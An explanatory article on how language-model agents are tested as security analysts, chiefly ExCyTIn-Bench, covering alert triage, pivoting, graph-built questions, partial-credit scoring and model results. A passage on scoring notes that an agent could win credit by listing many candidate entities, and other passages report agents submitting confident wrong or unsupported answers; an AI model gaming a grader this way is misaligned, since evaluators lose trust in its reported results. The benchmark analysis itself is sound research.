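# Testing language-model agents as security analysts: investigations that start from an alert

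## How an analyst works outwards from a security alert

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, networks and accounts for signs of attack. Much of its work begins with an alert, a notice that a detection rule or security product raises when recorded activity looks suspicious. An analyst looks up the account, machine or file in the alert, finds other records that mention it, and keeps going until the events make sense. Since 2025, researchers have built tests of whether language-model agents can do the same with recorded logs. An agent here is a language model that chooses its own searches and reads the results until it submits an answer. The tasks and most of the vocabulary in these tests come from the way human analysts work.

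### The team, the alert and the tiers

*11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from the American non-profit research company MITRE, describes the security operations centre (SOC) as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) puts the typical size of a SOC team at two to ten people. They work from telemetry, the logs of activity on machines, networks, accounts and cloud services, which analysts search through a central SIEM (security information and event management system). Some teams also look for intruders that no alert has flagged, which is called threat hunting. MITRE treats it as a separate function that a SOC adds once its ordinary incident work is mature.

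An alert contains little information. The network alerts that Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024) each held a time, the internet addresses involved, a category and some other metadata. The entities in a record are the accounts, machines, addresses, files and processes that appear in it. An indicator is an entity or value that points to attacker activity and that an analyst can search for elsewhere. Analysts often label what they find with entries from ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attacker tactics (what the attacker is trying to achieve) and techniques (how). Phishing, for instance, is technique T1566.

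SOCs typically divide the work into tiers. *‘Give Me Structure’* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) describes an arrangement in which junior tier-1 analysts triage each alert, either dismissing it or escalating it. Tier-2 and tier-3 analysts then investigate in depth, inform the customer and consider what to do about the attack. Kersten and colleagues allowed about ten minutes per alert when they planned a triage experiment, whereas Yang and colleagues found that investigations after a successful attack lasted 53 days on average, across the 28 attacks with usable dates.

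Kersten and colleagues worked with three senior analysts to develop a four-stage triage procedure. The analyst checks whether the alert is relevant to the SOC, looks for other alerts around it, gathers context about the machine, and then looks for evidence that an attack took place and succeeded. They tested the procedure with ten tier-1 analysts. Across the whole group, the analysts judged 94.6% of the unimportant alerts correctly but only 77.2% of those that deserved escalation. Those who used the procedure got 88.6% of the important alerts right, against 65.9% for those who did not. Ten analysts in one SOC is a small sample, but errors on important alerts matter because an alert that tier 1 dismisses by mistake may never get a second look, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, whereas one escalated by mistake does.

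### An invented investigation

A security alert might go off when someone signs in to a payroll clerk's account with the right password from an internet address in a country where the clerk has never worked. The alert lists two entities, the account and the address. The clerk may be travelling or using a virtual private network (VPN) that makes the connection appear to come from abroad, or someone else may have the password.

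The analyst first searches the sign-in log for the account over the past month. The search returns about forty sign-ins from head office, including one at 09:10 the same morning. Four minutes is too short to travel between the two countries, but a VPN could still produce this pattern. A search for the IP address in the alert finds no other account, whereas a search for the company's own VPN gateway would find dozens. Password theft now looks more likely, and a tier-1 analyst could reasonably escalate the case here. Whoever takes it over will want to know how the password was exposed.

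Passwords often leak through email, so the analyst next searches messages sent to the account over the previous day. Most are routine, but in one, sent at 08:51, an outside sender promised a corrected payslip and included a link. The log of link clicks shows a click from the clerk's laptop at 08:55. The analyst then checks the laptop's file records from around that time and finds that a new program appeared in the downloads folder a minute after the click. The program may not have run, so the analyst checks the process records. They show that it ran at 08:57 and opened a connection to the address in the original alert. This connection is the first evidence linking the email to the sign-in.

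The analyst still needs to know whether the attack has spread, so they search every machine's logon records for the clerk's account and its file records for the program's hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. The searches show that the account logged on to a payroll server from the laptop at 09:31 and that a copy of the program was on the server at 09:33. Process records show that the copy ran. The analyst then checks whether the attack spread from the server. No third machine has the file or has contacted the outside address, and the clerk's account did not log on to any other machine.

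At this point the analyst stops searching and writes up the case, with a timeline, the account, two machines, file and address involved, and a recommendation to disconnect both machines and reset the password. Stopping is still a judgement, because the last searches would also have found nothing if the attacker had slightly altered the program, which changes its hash, and taken over a second account on the server.

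*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 57 log tables from a fictional company. The records are of ordinary kinds, with separate tables for sign-ins, emails, link clicks, files, processes and logons.

### Pivoting, and how it goes wrong

Analysts call each of these moves a pivot. Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz (2013), in *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis*, define pivoting as extracting a data element and using it with data sources to discover related elements. The analyst needs both, since a hash is no use without a log that records hashes. They regard pivoting as a form of hypothesis testing. Each element suggests hypotheses about the intrusion, and the results of the pivot strengthen, weaken or change them and usually suggest new ones.

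The model takes its name from a diagram with four corners. In every intrusion event an adversary uses a capability (malware, say) over some infrastructure (an internet address) against a victim, and the lines between the corners mark possible pivots. Caltagirone and colleagues give an example with five steps:

1. A victim discovers malware on its network.
2. Analysts take the malware apart and find the domain name from which it receives commands.
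3. They look up the domain and get an internet address.
4. They search the firewall logs for that address and find other infected machines.
5. They read the registration details of the address, which may identify the adversary.

The diagram shows only possible discoveries, and the paper warns that attackers often register infrastructure under false details.

Shared entities are a more everyday problem. Hundreds of staff in an office may share one internet address, so a search for that address returns hundreds of accounts that have only the office in common. Service accounts, which programs use for routine jobs, cause the same problem. Suppose the payroll server's logon records also include a backup account that logs on to three hundred machines every night. A pivot on that account produces three hundred possible victims and almost no information, unless the attacker has taken over the account,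 in which case it is the best lead in the investigation. The analyst needs to know what the account normally does to interpret its records.

Yang and colleagues found real examples in the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The most persistent apparent attacker in their data, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking system. In one genuine break-in, the victim's address had alerts on the day of the attack, but they were unrelated to it. An investigator who pivoted from the address to those alerts would have wrongly linked them to the break-in.

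### Why so few alerts lead to an attack

A detection rule matches behaviour and has no access to the reason behind it. A vulnerability scan looks much the same whether a criminal runs it or the organisation's own staff do. When a rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that organisation, researchers speak of a benign trigger. Yang and colleagues sorted 14,429,534 alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause:

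| Cause | Share | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Benign triggers | 48.91% | 7,057,012 |
| Attacks that failed | 27.37% | 3,948,645 |
| Unknown | 23.72% | 3,422,763 |
| Attacks that succeeded | 0.01% | 1,114 |

Security testers working for the organisation accounted for 2.7 million of the benign triggers, and logging failures for another 2.6 million. About half of the alerts were demonstrably benign, more than a quarter came from real attackers whose attempts failed, and the unknown group could include attacks that the SOC missed, so it is a little imprecise to say that most alerts are benign. The figures come from one research centre with an unusually open network and exclude alerts from software on individual machines.

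The imbalance makes accuracy, the share of all alerts that a system judges correctly, a poor score. If only the 1,114 alerts from successful attacks are worth escalating, a system that dismisses everything is right on 14,428,420 of 14,429,534 alerts, an accuracy of 99.99%, but misses every successful attack. A system that escalates 99% of those 1,114 alerts and 1% of the rest catches about 1,103 of them and wrongly escalates about 144,284 others. Its accuracy is 99%, lower than the first system's.

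Three other measures expose the difference:

- Recall is the share of real attacks, events or findings that the system identifies. The second system has a recall of 99%, the first a recall of zero.
- The false-negative rate is the share of attack-related alerts that the system wrongly dismisses. For alerts it equals one minus recall.
- Precision is the share of escalated alerts that really are attack-related. For the second system it is 1,103 out of 145,387, or 0.8%, so analysts would open about 132 cases to find one that mattered.

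Many studies combine precision and recall into a single number, F1, their harmonic mean, which is low whenever either of them is low.

Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are in the data. ALERT-BENCH, the triage test that Tsegai and colleagues built, has 225 attack-related alerts among 1,247, so a system that dismissed every alert would be right 82% of the time. The hypothetical system above, with the same error rates, would reach a precision of about 96% on this test. Part of the difference from the earlier result arises because ALERT-BENCH counts an attacker's preliminary scanning as attack-related and the calculation above does not. Even so, precision on a test with many attacks is a poor guide to the workload in a real SOC.

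Recall can also be misleading, because it depends on whether the scorer counts alerts or attacks. Of the 1,114 alerts from successful attacks, 1,101 came from a single intrusion, in which the attacker used a hijacked database server to scan other machines and guess passwords. Two other attacks produced the remaining 13. A system that recognised only the database-server intrusion would have a recall of 98.8% by alerts but 33% by attacks.

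### The same loop with an agent

An agent follows the analyst's routine by reading and writing text. A surrounding program gives the model the alert or question and a description of its tools. The model writes a query, the program runs it and adds the result to what the model can read, and the model writes another query or submits its answer. One action and its result make a turn. In Wu and colleagues' test, a run ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit, which was 25 turns in their main comparison of models. The agent writes its queries in SQL, a standard database language, and isn't given a list of the tables or their columns, so it has to spend some turns finding out what the database contains. Tsegai and colleagues instead give the agent a few ready-made operations, such as fetching alerts by rule, machine and time, or searching events for an entity.

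Agents do not always take the expected route. In one run that Wu and colleagues report, the reference solution was to find a user's ID and then use it to find the account's security identifier. The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, went through two email logs instead and reached the right identifier. A test that compared its path with the reference would have marked it down, even though its investigation was sound.

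The final score on such a run depends on several abilities. The most basic is writing valid queries. Across the models that Wu and colleagues tested, the share of queries that succeeded had a correlation of 0.86 with the final score. This suggests that much of what looks like investigative skill is skill with the database, but does not prove it, since a stronger model is probably better at everything. An agent also has to choose which lead to follow next, and it can write flawless queries about the backup account without ever looking at the email. A third ability is reading the evidence, which a test can isolate by giving the model the relevant records so that it does not have to search for them.

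Deciding when to stop is harder to observe. An empty result shows only that one search returned nothing, but Tsegai and colleagues found that agents often treated it as support for closing an alert.

The analyst then reports the findings. Moosmann and colleagues showed twelve analysts in a European SOC six cases from their own systems and asked for a verdict and a reason. The verdict was right in 83% of answers, but only 39% of the explanations gave the actual cause. If professionals can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, models presumably can too, and a test that scores only the verdict will not detect this.

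Answers longer than a verdict are harder to score because a correct answer can take many forms. Many tests therefore use an LLM judge, a second language model that compares the agent's answer with the ground truth, the recorded facts about the attack. Wu and colleagues adopted one because agents kept ignoring the answer format, for example by giving a full email address where the reference had only the user name. Their judge can accept an answer that offers two candidates when only one is right, because the security experts they consulted thought such an answer was still useful to an analyst. They checked 163 graded runs by hand and agreed with the judge on all of them. They attribute much of this agreement to the task, in which the judge usually has a single name, address or identifier to look for.

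## Building questions from a graph of alerts and entities

The answers in ExCyTIn-Bench are short because of how Wu and colleagues built the questions. They staged attacks on a fictional company, linked each resulting alert to the accounts, machines and files named in it, and had a language model write questions about the links. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, whose products recorded the activity. They posted the benchmark in July 2025 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

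### Eight attacks on a ski company

The company, Alpine Ski House, exists to demonstrate security products. It has its own tenant (an organisation's private area in Microsoft's Azure cloud), with accounts, mailboxes, machines and full monitoring. In the summer of 2024 the researchers staged eight attacks there, each copied from a real one. For instance, the ransomware attack follows a 2021 campaign by a group known as Manatee Tempest.

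| Incident | Attack | Length in minutes | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Password theft, spread to other machines, ransomware | 47 | 98 |
| 34 | Word document that installs a backdoor | 80 | 82 |
| 38 | Malicious code that runs in memory and hides inside Notepad | 25 | 11 |
| 39 | Takeover of the server that manages the company's accounts | 475 | 98 |
| 55 | Phishing, then theft of the keys that sign login tokens | 7,739 | 100 |
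| 134 | Hijacked mailbox used to send fraudulent email | 17 | 57 |
| 166 | Hijacked account used to reach financial records | 88 | 87 |
| 322 | Phishing, then theft of the company's password database | 11 | 56 |

The 57 log tables have between 8 and 139 columns each. They hold raw records and the alerts and incidents that Microsoft's products produced from them. Before releasing the data, the researchers replaced names and internet addresses with invented ones. They replaced each one the same way throughout, so an agent can still follow an address from one table to another.

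Each attack has its own database, a slice of the logs covering between two hours and five days. The databases average about 365,000 rows, or about 115,000 without incident 55, which contains most of the rows. The researchers also compiled a single log of all eight attacks over 44 days, with 14.3 million rows. By default the agent gets only the slice, so it doesn't have to search the full 44 days for the attack.

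*LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, by SentinelLABS researchers at the security company SentinelOne, calls this set-up a "Microsoft snow globe". The logs are tidy, the detection rules are carefully chosen, and the eight attacks are well known, whereas many organisations mix several cloud providers and have badly configured sensors. A high score may therefore not carry over to real organisations, but this matters less for a low score, since an agent that gets lost in tidy logs is unlikely to do better in untidy ones. Staging the attacks also produces logs that can be published, which few real customers would allow with their own.

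### Alerts on one side, entities on the other

Wu and colleagues found that simply giving a model all the details of an incident and asking for questions and answers produced generic questions that ignored the links between alerts and entities. Some had no definite answer, and others were about security knowledge that wasn't in the logs.

They therefore built a graph G = (U, V, E) for each incident, where U is the set of alerts, V is the set of entities, and E is the set of lines between them. Each line joins an alert to an entity listed in it, never two alerts or two entities, which makes the graph bipartite. Drawing it takes no judgement, because each row of the alert table already lists its entities. Detection rules run at intervals and often raise the same alert again, so the researchers removed repeats first. If an incident's graph had separate pieces, they kept the largest one.

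Suppose that the attack on the payroll clerk had raised three alerts:

| Alert | Entities |
|---|---|
| Link alert: someone clicked a malicious link | Sender's address, link, clerk's account |
| Laptop alert: a suspicious program started | Clerk's account, laptop, program's hash |
| Server alert: an unknown program started | Program's hash, payroll server |

The clerk's account appears in both the link alert and the laptop alert, and the program's hash appears in both the laptop alert and the server alert. These shared entities hold the graph together, and a path runs through them:

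link alert – clerk's account – laptop alert – program's hash – server alert – payroll server

An analyst who searches for the account, finds the laptop alert and then searches for the hash makes two pivots along this path.

### From a path to a question

The construction has five steps, shown here on the payroll graph:

1. Choose a start alert and an end alert, such as the link alert and the server alert.
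2. Among the entities in the start alert, find those farthest from the end alert and pick two at random as context. The clerk's account is three lines from the server alert, while the sender's address and the link are each five lines away. The context is therefore the sender and the link.
3. Among the entities in the end alert, find those farthest from the start alert and pick one as the answer. The hash is three lines from the link alert and the payroll server is five, so the answer is the server.
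4. Give a language model both alerts and the chosen entities, and have it write the question.
5. Find the shortest path from the start alert to the answer, and have a model turn it into a step-by-step reference solution.

The question might read: "An outside sender emailed a link to the company, and someone clicked it. In the same incident, an unknown program started on a server. What is the server's name?" The reference solution finds the account, then the hash, then the server. Choosing distant entities keeps the path long. If the question mentioned the clerk's account, the agent could skip the first step.

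Wu and colleagues point out that the graph may be missing some other routes to the answer, because the raw logs contain many links that no alert recorded.

The writing model has instructions to ask for one definite answer and to keep that answer out of the context, but it can still get the wording wrong. One sample question in its instructions asks when a machine last launched PowerShell, a Windows command tool, and under which process number. The answer comes from an alert about a single launch, and nothing in the alert shows that this launch was the last. An agent that searched the process records thoroughly could therefore find a later one and be marked wrong. The researchers filtered the questions afterwards, which may have removed some of these faults.

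Any two alerts can yield a question, and the instructions also allow an alert to pair with itself, so an incident with n alerts can yield up to n² questions. The largest incident has 68 alerts and allows 4,624 questions, while the smallest has 4 alerts and allows 16. The maximum for all eight incidents combined is 7,542. Wu and colleagues describe this figure in their abstract as the number of questions generated, but in an appendix as the most that the graphs allow.

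The test set has 589 questions. The researchers took about 70% of the questions from incidents that had fewer than 150 questions, and at most 100 questions from each of the other incidents, so that the largest incident would not dominate the set. *CT0* (2026), a cybersecurity model paper that reuses the benchmark, reports 599 questions in the current public version.

The remaining questions are for training. The training and test questions come from the same graphs, so an agent could memorise parts of the test paths during training. To limit this, the researchers compared many random splits to find one in which training and test paths shared few links. Both sets still involve the same accounts, machines and attacks, so a good result after training would not show that an agent could handle an attack it had not seen in training.

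### What the agent can do

An agent can only run an SQL query or submit an answer. Its instructions leave out the database layout because a full description would cover about 1,700 columns, but the agent can run queries to list the tables and get a description of each one.

A query returns at most 15 rows and 100,000 characters. If a search matches 300 sign-ins, the agent gets 15 of them and has to narrow the search or have the database count and group the results. A run scores zero if the agent reaches the turn limit without submitting an answer, even if it had already found the right record.

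The GPT-4o run that went through two email logs used 16 turns. Its question describes a sign-in from an anonymous internet address and asks for the security identifier of the account involved in a suspicious inbox rule, which an attacker can use to hide incoming mail. The agent spent five turns listing tables and looking up columns, two on queries that failed, two on queries that returned nothing and six on queries that returned records. It submitted its answer on the last turn.

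Wu and colleagues defend hiding the layout by arguing that analysts also explore unfamiliar logs. This is reasonable for a new analyst or a consultant called in after an attack. But someone who has worked in a SOC for a month knows where the sign-ins are logged, while the agent starts every question without that knowledge. A low score may partly reflect this disadvantage, and the researchers invite others to run the test with the full layout in the prompt.

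### How the reward works

A correct answer earns 1. If the answer is wrong, the scoring program checks whether it contains the result of any intermediate step in the reference solution, counting back from the end. The step just before the answer is worth 0.4, the one before that 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the next 0.064, and so on. For a solution with n steps, the reward for a wrong answer is

r = 0.4·c(n−1) + 0.4²·c(n−2) + … + 0.4^(n−1)·c(1)

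where c(i) is 1 if the submitted answer contains the result of step i and 0 if it does not. The payroll question has three steps, and its possible rewards are:

| Submitted answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| The payroll server (step 3, the correct answer) | 1 |
| The clerk's account and the program's hash (steps 1 and 2) | 0.56 |
| The program's hash (step 2) | 0.4 |
| The clerk's account (step 1) | 0.16 |
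| The laptop | 0 |

However long the path, a wrong answer can never reach 0.67.

In its announcement of the benchmark, Microsoft (2025) promises step-by-step reward signals "for each investigative action". The published rule is narrower. It compares the submitted answer with the reference solution and ignores the agent's queries. Suppose two agents both find the account and the hash but wrongly conclude that the program ran only on the laptop. An agent that submits just the laptop's name scores 0, while one that submits "the program with this hash, started from the clerk's account, ran on the laptop" scores 0.56 for the same investigation and the same mistake. The basic prompt asks only for the final answer, so an agent that follows it closely is more likely to lose this partial credit.

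Partial credit also means that the average reward is not the share of questions solved. On a hundred two-step questions, an agent that solves 50 and earns nothing on the others averages 0.5. So does an agent that solves 40 and earns 0.4 on each of 25 more by submitting the intermediate entity. Security Risk Advisors' *Examining the ExCYTIn-Bench Approach for Benchmarking AI Incident Response Capabilities* (2026) reports that the partial credit was hard to reproduce without the original graphs and that the company would use pass-or-fail scoring instead. That loses some information but makes the average easier to interpret.

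An agent might also gain credit by listing many entities, because the rule deducts nothing for wrong ones and the judge already accepts two candidates when one is right. The judge did reject a list of three internet addresses, but none of them was correct. An agent unsure which machine the program had reached could name every machine in the incident, though it is unclear how long a list the judge would accept. The experts' argument for leniency does not justify accepting forty candidates. Exact matching would stop such lists from earning credit, but it would also reject some good answers in the wrong format. *CT0* uses exact matching for the 567 of the 599 questions whose answers fit a fixed format.

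Even exact matching cannot show whether the agent had grounds for its answer. In the inbox-rule run, the agent found the account from the sign-in, then found an alert about a malicious link for the same account and submitted the identifier in that alert. It never opened a record of the inbox rule. The route to the account was sensible and the answer was right, but the last step was an assumption. *CT0* reports a similar problem in experiments where the agents had no access to the alert tables. For 2 of one model's 14 correct answers, the records it had retrieved contained no supporting evidence.

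### Does a longer path make a harder question?

Wu and colleagues propose measuring difficulty by the length of the shortest path. Paths alternate between alerts and entities, so a path from an alert to an entity always has an odd number of lines. In the sample solutions they gave the writing model, each alert and the entity after it form one step, so a path of five lines has three steps. The table applies this pattern to the test set and also shows the average reward across the models they tested.

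| Lines in path | Steps | Test questions | Highest reward for a wrong answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 46 | 0 | 0.347 |
| 3 | 2 | 413 | 0.4 | 0.249 |
| 5 | 3 | 98 | 0.56 | 0.237 |
| 7 | 4 | 31 | 0.624 | 0.328 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 | 0.65 | not reported |

The average falls as expected up to five lines but rises again at seven. Wu and colleagues suspect that some of the longest paths have easier alternatives outside the graph, and they caution that 31 questions is a small sample. Partial credit also makes the averages harder to compare, because a wrong answer to a seven-line question can earn up to 0.624, while a wrong answer to a one-line question earns nothing. Two groups of questions can therefore have the same average but different success rates.

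A more basic problem is that a question has to describe the end alert to be clear, so an agent can search for that alert directly. On the payroll question, it could look through the alert table for an unknown program on a server, open the server alert and read off the name, without needing the account or the hash.

Something close to this happens in a run that Wu and colleagues reuse as a demonstration for other agents. The question, which starts from an investigation on a particular machine, is which account was associated with a suspicious PowerShell command. The agent searched the alert titles for PowerShell, but got no results when it tried to limit the search to that machine. It then dropped the machine from the query and submitted the account that came up, without establishing a link between the two alerts. Path length thus measures distance in the alert graph, and an agent may need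 to make far fewer pivots than the path length suggests.

Most of the paths are short. Of the 589 questions, 459 have at most one intermediate step, so the finer gradations of the reward apply to fewer than a quarter of them. In four of the eight incidents, no path is longer than three lines. The attacks partly explain this. Alerts that share an account or a machine are only one entity apart, and the Word document in incident 34, for example, affected one user on one machine.

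### What the questions leave out

An attacker's action that raised no alert is not in the graph, so it cannot be the answer to a question. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues remove the alert tables from the database to imitate an attack that detection rules missed, and agents do worse without the tables. But the questions stay the same, so the agents are still looking for activity that some rule caught. The experiment shows how well agents investigate without alerts to guide them, but not whether they would notice activity that no rule covers.

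Every question also presupposes an attack, so the agent never has to decide whether an alert is harmless, which is the decision that Tsegai and colleagues test. The wording also reveals part of the investigation. An analyst who had only the anonymous sign-in would have to think to check the inbox rules, whereas the agent learns from the question that a suspicious rule exists. SentinelLABS similarly complains that the benchmark never has an agent "run this incident to ground". The agent can also decide more easily when to stop, because it knows what kind of answer it needs.

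The questions often include times as well, which Wu and colleagues mention to explain why agents did only slightly worse on the 44-day log than on the slices. A time narrows 44 days of records to a small window, although it may not match the logs exactly. The inbox-rule question gives 11:01:27 for the sign-in, and the agent's search for that exact second returned nothing. The researchers' summary of the incident puts the sign-in at 10:56, and the agent found it by searching the whole day. Real alerts carry times too, so it is fair to give the agent the start alert's time. Giving it the end alert's time would be more generous, since an analyst would normally have to discover when the attacker's next move happened.

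## How agents performed on the graph-based questions

The highest published score on the 589 test questions is an average reward of 0.606, from an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Wrong answers can earn partial credit, so 0.606 is not the share of questions the agent solved. In their main comparison, Wu and colleagues allowed 25 turns per question and set each model's temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from its choice of words.

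### Scores from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5

The table gives the results for 12 of the 19 models.

| Model | Developer | Released | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 0.293 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 0.222 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | December 2024 | 0.085 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April 2025 | 0.290 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 0.338 |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | April 2025 | 0.368 |
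| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 0.456 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 0.344 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | Alibaba | July 2025 | 0.302 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | September 2025 | 0.487 |
| GPT-5.1 (high reasoning) | OpenAI | November 2025 | 0.582 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | 0.606 |

The best score doubled in the eighteen months after GPT-4o came out. The best result reported in the paper rose more steeply, from 0.368 in the July 2025 version to 0.606 in the 2026 version, partly because the later version tested more models. The 0.368 came from o4-mini, but OpenAI released o3 in the same month, so a better agent was already available when the first version appeared.

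Some of the improvement comes from letting models reason for longer before they act. In October 2025, Microsoft reported that GPT-5 (August 2025) averaged 56.2% on its high reasoning setting. According to SC Media, the same model scored 37.5% on the low setting. The drop is nearly 19 percentage points, or a third of the higher score, though Microsoft describes it as "nearly 19%". Because both results come from one model, they are better evidence that longer reasoning helps than a comparison between models that differ in many other ways.

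SentinelLABS criticizes the benchmark for reporting results without confidence intervals. By a rough calculation, chance in which 589 questions were included, each scored between 0 and 1, could move an average near 0.6 by about 0.04 in either direction. The difference of 0.024 between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 is therefore too small to show which is better, while the difference of 0.095 between GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is probably real. The calculation doesn't account for the choice of attacks. All the questions come from the same eight, and a different eight could change the scores by more.

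A current model would probably beat 0.606. Wu and colleagues still gave that score as the best result when they presented the paper at ICML in 2026, but the newest models they tested date from November 2025. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model is ahead of Opus 4.8 in cyber capabilities. How much higher a current model would score is unknown. Developers now tend to report other tests, and ExCyTIn-Bench is not among the five cyber capability evaluations that Anthropic listed in the card.

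Even Microsoft has partly moved on from ExCyTIn-Bench. In March 2026, it released CTI-REALM, which builds on ExCyTIn-Bench but tests whether agents can write detection rules. Microsoft's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* (2026) also leaves out ExCyTIn-Bench, which is less surprising because the company built that model to find and fix software flaws.

Memorised answers probably don't explain the rise in scores up to late 2025. Wu and colleagues argue that the benchmark was too new to be in any model's training data, which is plausible for models released within months of it. The argument is weaker for newer models, since the questions and answers are now public.

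### Differences between the eight attacks

The averages conceal large differences between incidents. Here "long paths" are those of more than three lines in the alert graph.

| Incident | Questions | With long paths | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: ransomware | 98 | 21 | 0.338 | 0.530 | 0.567 |
| 34: Word document | 82 | 0 | 0.293 | 0.639 | 0.754 |
| 38: code in memory | 11 | 0 | 0.364 | 0.727 | 0.764 |
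| 39: server takeover | 98 | 37 | 0.273 | 0.506 | 0.491 |
| 55: login-token keys | 100 | 40 | 0.249 | 0.521 | 0.514 |
| 134: hijacked mailbox | 57 | 0 | 0.491 | 0.779 | 0.825 |
| 166: financial records | 87 | 0 | 0.166 | 0.568 | 0.545 |
| 322: password database | 56 | 32 | 0.315 | 0.625 | 0.664 |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.825 on the hijacked mailbox but only 0.491 on the server takeover, where no model scored above 0.506. The same agent could therefore perform quite differently for an organisation that mostly deals with fraudulent email than for one whose account servers are under attack.

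*DiagChain* (2026), a later benchmark paper, cites these results as evidence that performance varies with path length, but the pattern is weak. The financial-records attack has no long paths, but it is still among the hardest for all three models in the table. The password-database attack has the largest proportion of long paths, yet Claude Opus 4.5 scored well above its own average on it. Partial credit and shortcuts may partly explain this.

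The scores for incident 38 deserve little weight. It has eleven questions, so one more correct answer raises an agent's score by 0.09.

### A right answer by a longer route

GPT-4o used up its turns investigating the suspicious inbox rule. The reference solution has two steps and goes directly from the user's ID to the account's security identifier.

The agent had the user's ID after five turns. It could have searched for the ID in the alert evidence, the table that lists the entities in each alert, but it turned to the email logs:

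1. On turn 8, after one failed query and a look at the column names, it found emails addressed to the user.
2. On turn 10, it searched a second log, which records what happens to messages after delivery, and found a message's identifier.
3. On turn 11, it searched the alert evidence for that message and found the number of an alert.
4. On turn 13, after looking in an empty table, it learned that the alert was about a click on a malicious link.
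5. On turn 15, it retrieved the security identifier listed in the alert, and on turn 16 it submitted it.

The detour did not lower the agent's score under the 25-turn limit. But the experiments on prompting and on the alert tables had a 15-turn limit, under which the same run would have scored zero even though the right identifier had already appeared. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o averaged 0.293 with a limit of 25 turns and 0.260 with a limit of 15.

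### What goes with a high score

Wu and colleagues count a query as successful if it runs and returns at least one record. They report a correlation of 0.86 between the share of successful queries and the reward. The other queries either produce an error or run properly and find nothing. Models with more errors scored lower, but those with more empty results tended to score higher.

This makes sense if weaker models often fail before the search begins. Suppose an agent is checking whether the payroll clerk's account logged on to a third machine. A weak model uses a column name that doesn't exist and gets an error, while a stronger one writes a valid query and gets a useful empty result. An empty result can therefore be a sign of a competent search, although it can also mean that the agent searched the wrong table or the wrong second.

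GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) and GPT-4.1-nano (April 2025) submitted answers to a large share of the questions and got most of them wrong, while o4-mini submitted less often and scored higher. Wu and colleagues interpret the frequent wrong answers as overconfidence. The scoring doesn't discourage this, because a wrong answer is penalized no more than running out of turns. In a SOC, a confident report that names the wrong machine could lead someone to disconnect that machine.

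The agents' rewards rose sharply between 5 and 15 turns, then flattened out between 15 and 25. The o4-mini agent's reward went from about 0.07 to 0.37 over the whole range. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google, April 2025) started at about the same level but reached only about 0.3, and the smallest models gained less. An agent that has misunderstood the database can easily spend its extra turns repeating the mistake. The curves cover only models from April 2025 or earlier, so they don't show whether GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5 would make better use of more turns, such as 40.

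Wu and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which two models worked together. Because o1 (December 2024) was expensive, GPT-4o took four of every five turns and o1 took the fifth. The pair scored 0.323, against 0.293 for GPT-4o alone. With o1-mini in place of o1, the pair scored 0.279, which was better than o1-mini alone but slightly worse than GPT-4o alone. An occasional turn by another model seems to help only if that model is good enough, though differences this small could be luck.

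### Examples, rules and repeated attempts

Wu and colleagues also tested whether better instructions or extra attempts would help. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini (early 2025), all old models now, and allowed 15 turns per attempt.

| Method | Attempts | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 1 | 0.260 | 0.165 | 0.219 |
| Strategy | 1 | 0.273 | 0.290 | 0.259 |
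| ReAct | 1 | 0.354 | 0.274 | 0.250 |
| Expel | 1 | 0.390 | 0.311 | 0.265 |
| Strategy + best-of-N | up to 3 | 0.473 | 0.418 | 0.382 |
| Strategy + reflection | up to 3 | 0.505 | 0.440 | 0.394 |
| ReAct + best-of-N | up to 3 | 0.563 | 0.423 | 0.378 |
| ReAct + reflection | up to 3 | 0.563 | 0.452 | 0.414 |

The strategy prompt explains that an incident consists of alerts with shared entities and advises the agent to start from the alert tables. This advice raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 0.125 but GPT-4o's by only 0.013.

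In ReAct, a model alternates between reasoning and acting. The basic prompt already includes instructions to do this, so the ReAct prompt differs by adding three worked examples from training questions. These examples raised GPT-4o's score by 0.094. They helped o3-mini much less, which OpenAI had already trained to reason at length.

Expel adds rules that a model has extracted from earlier runs, along with examples similar to the current question. One rule is to search by specific identifiers, such as alert or process numbers, before trying broader tables. Expel had the best single-attempt score on all three models and needed the fewest turns, about nine on average. Its longer prompt raised the cost to about 1.6 times that of the basic prompt on GPT-4o.

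The training questions come from the same eight attacks as the test questions, so a worked example can show which tables are useful for these attacks, or mention an account that appears in the test. *Continual Learning, Not Training* (2025) raises the same issue with newer models. In its experiment, GPT-5 monitors GPT-5-mini's work on the 98 questions about the ransomware attack and gives it guidance, which the system stores and retrieves for later questions about the same attack. Any improvement could come partly from better technique and partly from familiarity with the incident.

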